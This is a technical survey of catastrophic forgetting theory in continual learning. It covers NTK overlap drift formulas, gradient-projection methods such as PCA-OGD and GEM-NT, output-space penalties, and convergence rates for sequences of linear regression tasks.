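In a network with a fixed kernel, drift on an old task is the sum of the corrections from later tasks, evaluated at the old task's inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* expresses the relation between two tasks in this sum as a single matrix, and concludes that forgetting gets worse as tasks become more aligned. The formula is right, but the conclusion holds only under a condition, which can be found from an example with two inputs.

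### The drift formula

The derivation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones. For the Jacobian of task $\tau$,

$$J_\tau=U_\tau\Sigma_\tau V_\tau^\top .$$

The columns of $V_\tau$ are perpendicular unit directions in weight space, and the columns of $U_\tau$ are perpendicular unit patterns of change across the outputs. The diagonal of $\Sigma_\tau$ contains the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$. Moving the weights one unit along the $i$th column of $V_\tau$ changes the outputs by $\sigma_i$ times the $i$th column of $U_\tau$. Moving them perpendicular to all the columns of $V_\tau$ does not change the task's outputs.

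Training on a later task $k$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on moving the weights, changes them by the ridge regression solution $J_k^\top(J_kJ_k^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde y_k$, where $\tilde y_k$ is the residual. Substituting the decomposition of $J_k$ turns this into $V_kM_k\tilde y_k$. Multiplying by the Jacobian of the old task $S$ gives the change in its outputs, and adding up the later tasks gives the drift by the end of task $T$:

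$$\delta_{S\to T}=\sum_{k=S+1}^{T}U_S\,\Sigma_S\,O_{S\to k}\,M_k\,\tilde y_k,\qquad O_{S\to k}=V_S^\top V_k,\qquad M_k=\Sigma_k(\Sigma_k^2+\lambda I)^{-1}U_k^\top .$$

The product is easiest to follow from right to left. If the residual $\tilde y_k$ is zero, the weights don't move. $M_k$ converts the residual into distances along the new task's weight directions. With $\lambda=0$, it divides each part of the residual by a singular value, so fitting labels along a direction with a small singular value requires a large weight change. $O_{S\to k}$ is the NTK overlap matrix. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between one of the old task's directions and one of the new task's, so the matrix gives the part of the movement that lies along the old task's directions. $\Sigma_S$ scales that movement by how sensitive the old outputs are to it, and $U_S$ distributes the result over the old examples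 without changing its norm.

In the earlier two-weight example, the old gradient is $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(3,4)$, which has length 5 and direction $(0.6,0.8)$. The residual is $-1$. With $\lambda=0$, $M_k\tilde y_k=-1/5=-0.2$. The overlap is 0.6 and the old singular value is 1, so the drift is $1\times0.6\times(-0.2)=-0.12$, as before.

Unlike the no-forgetting theorem for OGD, the formula holds for any inputs from an old task, including test inputs, as long as $J_S$ contains their gradients. It also allows for one later task undoing the drift that another caused.

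Drift is still not the same as loss. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives the exact relation for squared error, which holds for any network and any training method. If $r$ is the old error in an output (prediction minus label) and $\Delta f$ is its drift, half the squared error changes by

$$\Delta f\,r+\tfrac12\,\Delta f^2 ,$$

averaged over the old inputs. The first term is zero if the network fitted the old labels exactly. Otherwise it can be negative, which is how drift can reduce the loss.

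### The bound by principal angles

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is zero, and their second is the usual angle between the planes.

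The singular values of $O_{S\to k}$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks' gradient subspaces. Writing $\theta_{S,k}$ for the smallest angle, the paper derives the bound

$$\|\delta_{S\to T}\|^2\le\sigma_{S,1}^2\sum_{k=S+1}^{T}\cos^2\theta_{S,k}\,\|M_k\tilde y_k\|^2 .$$

The last factor is the squared distance the weights move during task $k$. With one later task, the drift is therefore at most the product of the old task's largest singular value, the cosine of the smallest angle, and the distance moved.

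The bound is wrong as written when there are several later tasks, because its proof, like Bennani and colleagues', bounds the square of a sum by the sum of the squares. A lemma in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that the squared length of a sum of $m$ vectors is at most $m$ times the sum of their squared lengths, so multiplying the right-hand side by the number of later tasks, $T-S$, repairs the bound.

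Even with one later task, the bound can be far above the actual drift, because it uses only the smallest angle. Evron and colleagues give an example with four weights. The first task has the single input $(1,0,0,0)$ with label $1/\sqrt2$. The second task repeats that example and adds the input $(0,1,0,0)$ with the same label. The second task doesn't conflict with the first, so the network forgets nothing. But the two tasks share a direction, so the smallest angle is zero and its cosine is 1. The weights move a squared distance of $1/2$ to fit the additional input, so the bound on squared drift is $1/2$ (or $1/4$ on the paper's own scale, which averages over both tasks). The exact formula correctly gives zero drift because the weights move only along the direction that the tasks don't share. The overlap matrix is $(1\;\;0)$ and the movement is $(0,\,1/\sqrt2)$, so their product is zero.

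### Two inputs at an angle

The simplest case for studying how forgetting depends on the angle has one input per task, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of length 1, with an angle $a$ between them. The model is linear, its weights start at zero, and training fits each label exactly.

After the first task the weights are $y_1x_1$, so the model predicts $y_1\cos a$ for the second input. The residual is $y_2-y_1\cos a$. Training removes it by moving the weights that distance along $x_2$, and the old prediction drifts by

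$$\cos a\,(y_2-y_1\cos a).$$

The squared drift is $\cos^2a$ times the squared residual, and the residual depends on where the labels come from.

Suppose one random linear rule labels both inputs, with independent weights of mean 0 and variance 1. The model has learned the rule's component along $x_1$ from the first task. Only the part of $x_2$ perpendicular to $x_1$ is new, and its length is $\sin a$, so the expected squared residual is $\sin^2a$. If each task instead has its own independent rule, the expected squared residual is $1+\cos^2a$. The new label contributes 1, and the old rule's prediction, which the model has to unlearn, contributes $\cos^2a$.

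| Angle | Expected squared drift, shared rule: $\cos^2a\,\sin^2a$ | Expected squared drift, independent rules: $\cos^2a\,(1+\cos^2a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 0° | 0 | 2 |

Forgetting rises steadily as the inputs align if the two tasks have independent rules, but if they share a rule, it peaks when the inputs are 45° apart and then falls to zero, because the second task becomes a repetition of the first. More aligned tasks therefore cause more forgetting for a given residual. In practice, the residual usually changes with the alignment and can shrink faster than the overlap grows.

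Most cases lie between these extremes. If corresponding weights of the two rules have correlation $\rho$, the expected squared drift is $\cos^2a\,\big(1+(1-2\rho)\cos^2a\big)$. Identical inputs cause the most forgetting for any correlation up to 0.75, so similar inputs are safe only when the rules agree closely. Above 0.75, the worst angle is between 0° and 90°, and at $\rho=0.9$ it is about 38°.

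Evron and colleagues prove a general version for two tasks with a shared rule. The model forgets nothing, whatever the rule, if and only if every principal angle is 0° or 90°. Their worst case over all rules of bounded size has the same form, $\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$. They attribute their disagreement with the earlier conclusion to the looseness of the angle bound. That explains their four-weight example but not the two-input case, where each task has only one direction and the bound is an equality. In the two-input case, the mistake is treating the residual as fixed. Their restatement of the bound obscures this mistake because it replaces the distance the weights move with a larger quantity, which in this case doesn't shrink as the inputs align.

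The example also distinguishes avoidable from unavoidable forgetting. At any angle other than zero, some setting of the weights fits both labels, even if the rules are independent. Plain training misses this setting because it takes the shortest route to fitting the new label. OGD reaches it by moving perpendicular to $x_1$, but the distance is $1/\sin a$ times the residual, which at 10° is almost six times as far as plain training moves. At exactly 0°, with conflicting labels, no setting fits both. Störk describes this as a floor on the loss, which appears when two tasks share an active direction and conflict along it.

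Since the angle is only one of the factors, its correlation with forgetting can have either sign. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, studies a method that trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Steele fits a law in which forgetting increases with the angle, the opposite of the usual claim. The derivation is weak because one step replaces a term in $\cos\theta$ with one in $1-\cos^2\theta$ without a valid reason. On Split CIFAR-100, the correlation across pairs of tasks was $-0.507$, whereas the proposed law implies a positive one. Steele attributes both results to differences in task difficulty. The experiments had only eight to ten pairs of tasks, too few to settle the sign.

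### Which directions to protect

Methods that project the gradient change the formula in a simple way. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that a method still permits, the overlap matrix becomes

$$O_{S\to k}=V_S^\top P\,V_k .$$

For plain training, $P$ is the identity. OGD removes the gradients of randomly chosen old examples. The factor $M_k$ changes too, because the model must fit the new task's labels using only the permitted directions, which can lengthen the move.

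GEM-NT ("no transfer") is a simplified version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). It stores some examples from every old task, computes each task's average loss gradient on them, and projects every update perpendicular to those average gradients. GEM projects only if an update would raise an old task's loss, but GEM-NT always does, which makes the analysis linear but rules out updates that would have helped an old task.

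GEM-NT protects one direction per old task, the average loss gradient of that task's stored examples. Poorly fitted examples dominate this average because an example's loss gradient is its output gradient times its current error. Suppose two stored examples have output gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the network is wrong by 0.1 on the first and exactly right on the second. Their average loss gradient is $(0.05,0)$, so GEM-NT blocks changes to the first weight and leaves the second free. The example that the network fits exactly therefore has no protection, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* calls counterintuitive.

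PCA-OGD, the paper's own method, is meant to make better use of a limited memory. At the end of a task, it computes the gradients of a sample of examples, up to 3,000 in the experiments. It then uses principal component analysis to find the $d$ directions that account for most of the variation in these gradients, and stores those directions instead of $d$ individual gradients.

Suppose the old gradients are $(1,0.2)$ and $(1,-0.2)$ and the memory holds one direction. OGD might store the first. The only movement it then allows leaves the first output alone but changes the second by 0.39 per unit of distance. PCA-OGD stores $(1,0)$, so each output changes by 0.2. The total squared drift is 0.08 with PCA-OGD and 0.15 with OGD. In the bound, the old task's largest singular value gives way to its $(d+1)$th, the largest one left after removing the top $d$ directions. (The bounds for GEM-NT and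 PCA-OGD need the same factor of $T-S$ as the original.)

How much this helps depends on how quickly the singular values fall. On Rotated MNIST, 50 components account for 81% of the variance in the gradients and 200 account for 91%. On Permuted MNIST, the same numbers of components account for 53% and 72%, because randomly shuffling the pixels leaves the gradients with much less shared structure to compress.

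### The tests

The table gives average forgetting in percentage points. The two full MNIST sequences had 15 tasks each, with 5° of rotation per task in Rotated MNIST. Split MNIST had five tasks and Split CIFAR-100 had 20.

| | Plain training | EWC | OGD | PCA-OGD | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 29.57 | 13.44 | 16.52 | 11.67 | 9.86 |
| Permuted MNIST | 14.88 | 3.81 | 9.72 | 9.11 | 7.29 |
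| Split MNIST | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 2.82 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 22.69 | 6.56 | 8.27 | 5.39 | 31.36 |

Compression helped where the theory predicts it should. On Rotated MNIST, PCA-OGD cut OGD's forgetting by almost a third, and with a memory of 100 it did about as well as OGD with 200. On Permuted MNIST, compression made little difference, and EWC forgot least, but partly because it learned less. EWC's final accuracy on the last task was only 76%, compared with 91% for plain training.

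The accuracy tables don't test the formula for GEM-NT, because the experiments used A-GEM, which doesn't always project the gradient. A-GEM's up-to-date gradients may explain its lead on the two 15-task MNIST sequences, where the kernel kept changing from task to task. On Split CIFAR-100, the kernel hardly changed after the first task, and the methods with stored gradients did far better than A-GEM.

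After all 15 Permuted MNIST tasks, accuracy on the first task was 57% with plain training, 46% with OGD and 35% with PCA-OGD. This conflicts with the theory, because with a constant kernel, protecting an old task's gradients shouldn't reduce accuracy on that task so much. Stale gradients could be the cause, since projection makes the weights move further.

The paper also reports a linear regression problem with inputs spread evenly in all directions, where OGD forgot almost nothing and PCA-OGD's test loss fluctuated widely. It presents this as the worst case for compression, but the formula doesn't explain why PCA-OGD did so much worse. PCA makes the largest remaining singular value on the sample as small as any choice of $d$ directions can, so evenly spread data should remove any advantage PCA-OGD has over OGD but not make it much worse.

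To test the role of overlap directly, the paper plots the drop in accuracy on the first Rotated MNIST task against the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix between the first and fifteenth tasks. Less overlap went with less forgetting. But only the method and its memory vary across the plot, not the pair of tasks. The plot therefore supports reducing overlap by projection, but it doesn't show whether similar tasks cause more forgetting than dissimilar ones.

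The accuracies on individual tasks are more informative about that. Under plain training on Rotated MNIST, final accuracy was 93% on the fourteenth task, which is rotated 5° from the last, 84% on the tenth, and 26% on the first, which is rotated 70° from the last. Tasks very similar to the last one were forgotten least. Earlier tasks also had more training after them, which contributes to forgetting. But on Permuted MNIST, where all pairs of tasks are about equally dissimilar, accuracy fell only from 90% on the fourteenth task to 57% on the first. Nearby rotations share both their inputs and their labelling rule, like the small angles in the left column of the two-input table.

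### Predicting the whole drift vector

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use the same expression to forecast which predictions will change. For an old task $A$ and a new task $B$, the drift is

$$\Delta f_A=K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\tilde y_B ,$$

where $K_{AB}$ is the kernel between old and new inputs, and all the kernels use the weights at the end of task $A$. This is the earlier formula with a single later task, and Hidekel and Raviv acknowledge the close relation. The forecast requires the new task's inputs and labels, but no training on them.

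The predicted drift is exact if the model is linear in its trainable weights, the loss is squared error and training converges. The first condition holds when only a linear output layer is trained and everything below it, the backbone, is frozen. In tests on Split CIFAR-100 with three pre-trained image networks, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual drift was 0.994 for ResNet-18, a few millionths below 1 for ViT-B/16 and less than one millionth below 1 for DINOv2. Hidekel and Raviv attribute ResNet-18's lower similarity to incomplete convergence.

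In a linear model, these figures mainly confirm that the algebra and the code are correct. Cosine similarity also measures only the drift's direction, so a forecast twice the right size would get a perfect score. Similarity stayed above 0.99 for small networks trained from scratch on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, which is more interesting. This result probably doesn't extend to deep networks that are trained in full. Störk reports that a related forecast of forgetting, which uses the old task's curvature and assumes it stays fixed, has a correlation of only about 0.4 with actual forgetting in deeper networks.

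### A few directions carry most of the drift

The eigenvectors of the old task's kernel $K_{AA}$, here called modes, are the columns of $U_A$. Each mode is a pattern of change across the old outputs. The drift along mode $i$ is the singular value $\sigma_i$ times the distance the weights move along the matching direction $v_i$. In the small networks, one to six modes accounted for 50–90% of the squared drift.

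The drift is concentrated in a few modes partly because singular values usually fall quickly, which makes most modes hard to move. To test whether this fully explains the concentration, Hidekel and Raviv kept the kernels and replaced the real residual with a random one of the same length. They measured concentration by the participation ratio, which equals $m$ when $m$ modes share the drift equally. On Split MNIST, the ratio was 1.6 out of 500 dimensions for the real drift, compared with 123 for the random control and 16.5 for the kernel's own eigenvalues. A single mode carried 78% of the real drift.

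The control shows that the new labels determine which modes move, but not that those modes are specific to one pair of tasks. With a shared head, the targets for every new example are low on the old classes and high on a new one, so the residuals have a large component in common. That component would push the outputs for all the old images in the same direction, and a random residual lacks it. Shuffling the new labels among the new examples would be a better control because it would preserve the common component.

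The overall size of the cross-task kernel $K_{AB}$ also correlates with the amount of forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across ten pairs of Split MNIST tasks and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. This measure does not include the residual, so it should predict forgetting best when residuals are similar across task pairs. Split tasks with a shared head nearly meet this condition, because every new task introduces classes that the network has never been trained on.

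With frozen features and $C$ outputs, each eigenvalue of $K_{AA}$ occurs $C$ times. Hidekel and Raviv therefore expect the number of modes worth protecting to be about $C$ times the number of important directions in the features. They put the number of important directions at between one and five, which gives 10 to 50 modes for the ten digits. On Split MNIST, a penalty protecting one mode gave 43% accuracy, compared with 80% for ten modes, 85% for 50 and 83% for 100. This agrees with the rule, though it is more modes than the concentration of the drift would suggest, since the modes have to be chosen before seeing which ones later tasks disturb.

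### Penalties on weights and penalties on outputs

Hidekel and Raviv use this to design a remedy called the spectral penalty. It stores some old inputs as probes, along with the network's outputs on them, and penalises later changes in those outputs along the top $k$ modes. The version of Learning without Forgetting (LwF) they compare it with penalises changes in all the probes' outputs. The table gives accuracy (in per cent) and forgetting (in percentage points) after five tasks with a shared head.

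| | Split MNIST, accuracy | Split MNIST, forgetting | Split CIFAR-10, accuracy | Split CIFAR-10, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 19.7 | 99.6 | 17.5 | 85.8 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 99.5 | 18.7 | 88.7 |
| Replay | 56.7 | 53.3 | 21.5 | 82.7 |
| LwF | 80.3 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 77.4 |
| Spectral penalty | 77.9 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

The comparison with EWC gives LwF and the spectral penalty an unfair advantage, because both keep old inputs and EWC keeps none. LwF reached 80.3% with 50 of these stored inputs, or probes. Replay is a fairer comparison because it also stores old examples, and it scored more than 20 points lower on Split MNIST. Which of the two output penalties is better depends on how many probes are stored. With 20 probes, the spectral penalty reached 72% and LwF 67%, but with 200, LwF reached 92% and the spectral penalty 88%.

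After five Split MNIST tasks, the measured drift within the top ten modes was 305 with no remedy, 263 with EWC, 161 with LwF and 2 with the spectral penalty. LwF reached accuracy similar to the spectral penalty's, even though it allowed about 80 times as much drift in these supposedly vulnerable modes. Limiting that drift is evidently not the only way to keep a classifier's answers correct.

EWC identifies the right weights, with importance scores that had a rank correlation of 0.996 with how much each weight affects the vulnerable modes, but it fails because it scores each weight separately. Suppose an old output is $w_1+w_2$. Both weights are equally important, so EWC gives the same penalty to the change $(0.5,-0.5)$, which leaves the output unchanged, and to $(0.5,0.5)$, which raises it by 1. A penalty on the output itself penalises only the second change.

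In a linear model, drift along output mode $i$ is $\sigma_i$ times movement along the weight direction $v_i$, so blocking movement along the top $k$ weight directions keeps the top $k$ output modes fixed. PCA-OGD does this, and with a constant kernel and the same probes it would enforce exactly what the spectral penalty encourages. Hidekel and Raviv conclude that methods working on weights miss the vulnerable directions because those directions belong to output space, but that can't be the right distinction in a linear model. The difference that matters in the example above is whether a method scores weights one at a time or in combination. In a nonlinear network, output penalties have another advantage, because they respond to the current outputs and can pull them back after they drift. After four more tasks, the top modes had turned by an average of 26° on Split MNIST and 34° on CIFAR-10.

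The paper's main counter-evidence is the low accuracy of Gradient Projection Memory, which protects combinations of weights. On Split CIFAR-100 with a frozen backbone, it reached only about 10% accuracy, while the two output penalties reached 40%. But the model here is linear, so projecting out enough old directions must prevent its outputs from drifting on the inputs that supplied those directions. The low accuracy could come from failing to learn new tasks instead of forgetting old ones.

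EWC also preserved more than the table shows. In a separate test, the network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 with a shared head. Under EWC, it assigned 98.7% of the old digits to new classes. When the choice was restricted to the old classes, it got 84.4% right, compared with 29.8% for a network with no remedy. The network could still largely tell the old digits apart, but the new classes' outputs had grown so large that they almost always exceeded those of the old classes. With separate heads, which avoid comparing old classes with new ones, EWC reached 98.4% on Split MNIST and 88.4% on Split CIFAR-10.

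## Long sequences of linear regression tasks

Evron and colleagues studied whether the damage that new tasks do to earlier ones builds up over hundreds of tasks. They used a linear model with $d$ weights, trained on a sequence of regression tasks that each have fewer independent examples than weights. They assumed that some setting of the weights, $w^*$, fits every task exactly. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent runs on each task in turn until the error on that task is zero.

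### Learning as projection

Many settings of the weights fit any one task. Gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the task's inputs, so it ends at the fitting weights nearest to where it began:

$$w_t=w_{t-1}+X_t^+(y_t-X_tw_{t-1}).$$

The rows of $X_t$ are the inputs, and the pseudo-inverse $X_t^+$ gives the smallest weight change that produces a required change in the outputs. Since $y_t=X_tw^*$, subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives

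$$w_t-w^*=P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*),\qquad P_t=I-X_t^+X_t .$$

$P_t$ is a projection that removes the component of a vector in the span of the task's inputs. Learning a sequence of tasks therefore means applying one such projection after another to the same vector.

With two weights and one example per task, the weights are a point in the plane, and the settings that fit a task form a straight line. All the lines cross at $w^*$. Learning a task moves the weights to the nearest point on that task's line. If consecutive lines meet at an angle $\theta$, moving from one line to the next multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by $\cos\theta$. If the input of an old task has length 1, the error on that task is the distance from the current weights to its line.

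Stefan Kaczmarz proposed the same procedure in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. It moves to the nearest point that satisfies one equation, then repeats this with the next. Here each training example is an equation, and a task with several examples corresponds to a later "block" version of the method. Most of the older theory bounds the distance to $w^*$, which can shrink arbitrarily slowly. Forgetting can be small while this distance is still large, because when the lines are nearly parallel, a point far from their crossing can still be close to all of them.

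By Pythagoras, every move uses up some of the distance:

$$\|w_{t-1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2+\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

The squared lengths of all the moves therefore add up to at most $\|w^*\|^2$, however long the sequence is. On average, new tasks need smaller and smaller corrections, but the model can still forget old tasks.

### Sequences chosen to do harm

Evron and colleagues scale the problem so that $\|w^*\|$ and the singular values of every $X_t$ are at most 1. They define forgetting after $k$ fits as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, which then lies between 0 and 1. An adversary who chooses the tasks can bring forgetting arbitrarily close to 1, and the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$.

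An example with two weights shows why. The starting point is one unit from $w^*$, and the first task's line passes through both, so the starting weights already fit that task. The sequence contains 9,900 copies of the first task, followed by 100 tasks whose lines each turn by a further 0.9°, or 90° in total. Training on each of these 100 tasks shortens the distance to $w^*$ by only about 0.01%. At the end, the weights are still 0.988 away from $w^*$, but now at right angles to the first line. The squared error is 0.976 on the first task and averages 0.97 over all 10,000 tasks, even though the error on each new task was below 0.0003 before training on it. If the line had turned 90° in a single step, training would have moved the weights straight to $w^*$ and caused no forgetting.

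Repeating the tasks prevents this. If two tasks alternate, the worst-case forgetting after $k$ fits is about $1/(2e(k-1))$, where $e\approx2.718$. The angle between the two lines that gives this maximum shrinks from 45° after one round to 18° after five and 6° after fifty. Nearly parallel lines cause little forgetting at first, but each fit brings the point only slightly closer to $w^*$, so the error persists.

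For a cycle of $T\ge3$ tasks repeated more than $T$ times, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting is at least $T^2/(24ek)$. They also prove that it is at most $T^2/\sqrt k$, whatever the number of weights, and at most $T^2(d-r_{\max})/(2k)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent examples in any task. With ten tasks, the first upper bound stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until the model has gone through the cycle a thousand times. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) lists two later bounds for cycles. Ignoring constants, Kong and colleagues proved a bound of $T^3/k$, and Cai and Diakonikolas proved one of $T\sqrt{\log(k/T)}/k$ for training with a penalty on changing the weights.

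### Random order

The dependence on $T$ disappears if each task is drawn at random from the collection with replacement. Evron and colleagues bounded the expected forgetting in this case by $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $\bar r$ is the average number of independent examples per task. But $d$ counts all the weights, so the bound is useless for the highly overparameterised networks that linear models are supposed to approximate.

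Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed $d$ by treating each fit as one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a randomly chosen part of the data at each step. Let $f_m(w)$ be half the squared distance from $w$ to the nearest weights that fit task $m$. Its gradient is the vector from those nearest weights to $w$, so a step of size 1 lands exactly on them. Learning a whole task is therefore a single SGD step on $f_m$. Existing theorems about SGD mostly required smaller steps, or covered the average of the weights over training instead of the final weights. A new theorem gave

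$$\mathbb{E}\,L(w_k)\le\frac{2\,\|w^*\|^2R^2}{k^{1/4}},$$

where $L$ is half the squared error averaged over all the tasks and $R$ is the largest singular value of any $X_m$. Expected forgetting falls at the same rate.

The same rate holds when no task recurs, so random order alone prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. Benchmarks such as Permuted MNIST and randomly split data sets present their tasks in random order, so forgetting may fade without any remedy, which makes it harder to tell what a remedy contributes. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* also points out that real tasks often change gradually, and gradual change is what causes forgetting in the adversarial example above.

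The fourth root turned out to be a weakness of the proof. The squared length of the next move is twice $f_m$ for the next task, and these squared lengths add up to at most $\|w^*\|^2$. If their expected values never rose, the $k$th expected value would be at most $\|w^*\|^2/k$, but they can rise. Suppose the weights are one unit from $w^*$, nine of ten tasks share a line that passes through the weights, and the other task's line meets it at 45°. The expected squared length is then 0.05 for the next move and 0.0675 for the one after.

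*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to $1/\sqrt k$. Dereziński and Dong reached $1/k^{3/4}$ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026). Two months later, their *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) reached $1/k$ with a proof by two AI models. Gemini Deep Think connected the problem to functional analysis, and ChatGPT Pro then found an elementary argument. The argument uses $k+1$ random projections and leaves out each one in turn. Any $k$ of them have the same distribution as the $k$ fits, so the expected squared length of the next move equals the average increase in squared distance to $w^*$ from leaving one out. The increases add up to at most $3\|w^*\|^2$, however large $k$ is, so their average is at most $3\|w^*\|^2/(k+1)$.

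With $\|w^*\|=R=1$, the loss of an untrained model can be as high as 0.5. To guarantee an expected loss of 0.05, the fourth-root bound requires 2.56 million fits, while the new theorem implies a bound of $\frac{3}{2(k+1)}$, which requires 29. Levinstein and colleagues show that no algorithm can beat the $1/k$ rate in the worst case, because a learner has no information about tasks it hasn't yet drawn.

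Choosing each task to be as different as possible from the one before is less reliable than ordering tasks at random. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) studied these greedy orders in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* Average loss fell faster with greedy orders than with random ones, both on random data and when only a linear output layer was trained on CIFAR-100. But the researchers proved that a greedy order that never repeats a task can fail catastrophically.

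### A penalty on moving the weights

Levinstein and colleagues add an isotropic penalty, which treats every direction in weight space alike, unlike the curvature-weighted penalties of the EWC family. Task $t$ then minimises

$$\tfrac12\|X_tw-y_t\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

For a task with one input of length $R$, the weights move only a fraction $R^2/(R^2+\lambda_t)$ of the way to the nearest solution. Each penalised fit is again a single gradient step on a slightly different loss, and $\lambda_t$ controls the effective step size.

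A fixed penalty of $\lambda=R^2(\ln k-1)$ gives an expected loss of at most $5\|w^*\|^2R^2\ln k/k$. An increasing penalty,

$$\lambda_t=\frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2},$$

removes the logarithm and gives $20\|w^*\|^2R^2/(k+1)$. Over 100 tasks with one input of length $R$ each, the fixed penalty lets the weights move 22% of the way to each solution. The increasing one allows 19% on the first task but less than half a per cent on the last, which the model therefore hardly learns. Both formulas require knowing the length of the sequence in advance.

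Stopping gradient descent early works like a penalty, and Levinstein and colleagues get the same $1/k$ rate by reducing the number of gradient steps from task to task. When a task isn't trained to convergence, later tasks can lower its loss, so the rise in its loss may be negative. They therefore also bound the average error on the tasks seen so far, and get the same rate.

When they published these results, the best bound for plain training that depended only on $k$ was $1/k^{1/4}$, and they left open whether the penalty was necessary. Dereziński and Dong's theorem implies that the penalty isn't necessary, at least for the rate. The proven constant is also smaller without a penalty, although upper bounds can't show which method does better on a given sequence.

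The table lists the rates without constants. They apply when the labels are noiseless and all tasks share a solution. For the rows without a penalty, training must also run to convergence.

| Order of tasks | Penalty | Bound on forgetting or average loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, no repeats | None | Can approach 1 | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Two tasks alternating | None | $1/k$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
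| Cycle of $T$ tasks | None | $\min\{T^2/\sqrt k,\ T^2(d-r_{\max})/k\}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Cycle of $T$ tasks | None | $T^3/k$ | Kong and colleagues |
| Cycle of $T$ tasks | Fixed | $T\sqrt{\log(k/T)}/k$ | Cai and Diakonikolas |
| Random, with repeats | None | $(d-\bar r)/k$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Random, with repeats | None | $\min\{1/k^{1/4},\ \sqrt{d-\bar r}/k,\ \sqrt{T\bar r}/k\}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
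| Random, no repeats | None | $\min\{1/k^{1/4},\ (d-\bar r)/k\}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random, with repeats | None | $1/\sqrt k$ | Attia and colleagues |
| Random, with repeats | None | $1/k^{3/4}$, then $1/k$ | Dereziński and Dong |
| Random, with or without repeats | Fixed | $\log k/k$ | Levinstein and colleagues |
| Random, with repeats | Increasing | $1/k$ | Levinstein and colleagues |
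| Greedy, no repeats | None | May not fall to zero | Tsipory and colleagues |
| Greedy, with repeats | None | $1/k^{1/3}$ | Tsipory and colleagues |

### Noisy labels and conflicting tasks

If no single setting of the weights fits every example, the projections have no common point to approach. Suppose two tasks have the same input, of length 1, but labels of 1 and $-1$. Plain training fits the latest task exactly and has a squared error of 4 on the other, so the average is 2 however often the tasks alternate. With a penalty of $\lambda=9$, each update moves the weights only a tenth of the way toward fitting the current task, and they settle close to the weights that minimize the average squared error. The average is then 1.003, and the lowest possible is 1.

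Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give both a simpler proof of the $1/k$ rate and a bound that allows for such conflict. For moderate step sizes $\eta$, and ignoring logarithms, the bound on the excess loss has the form

$$\frac{\|w_0-w^*\|^2}{\eta k}+\eta\,\sigma_*^2 ,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point, $w^*$ is now the best compromise, and $\sigma_*^2$ is the mean squared gradient of the individual losses there. The second term doesn't shrink with $k$. For tasks with one input of length 1, a penalty of $\lambda$ amounts to a step size of $1/(1+\lambda)$, so a stronger penalty reduces the effect of the conflict but slows learning. This gives the penalty a purpose that it lacks when the labels are noiseless and the tasks agree. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026)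 identifies the best strength for long sequences with label noise and several teachers, and reports similar behaviour in simple neural networks.

### Typical tasks instead of the worst ones

Worst-case bounds hold for any inputs but may be far from what usually happens. With random inputs, it is possible to calculate the expected error exactly, even for noisy labels and tasks with different teachers. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived explicit formulas of this kind for overparameterised linear models. For $n$ examples per task with independent standard Gaussian inputs, the calculation takes one line. Let $v_i$ be the weights of task $i$'s teacher and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. Then

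$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t-v_i\|^2=\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\|w_{t-1}-v_i\|^2+\frac nd\,\|v_t-v_i\|^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{d-n-1}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared error on fresh, noiseless examples of task $i$. Each fit keeps a fraction $1-n/d$ of the previous error, replaces the rest with the disagreement between the two teachers, and adds a noise term.

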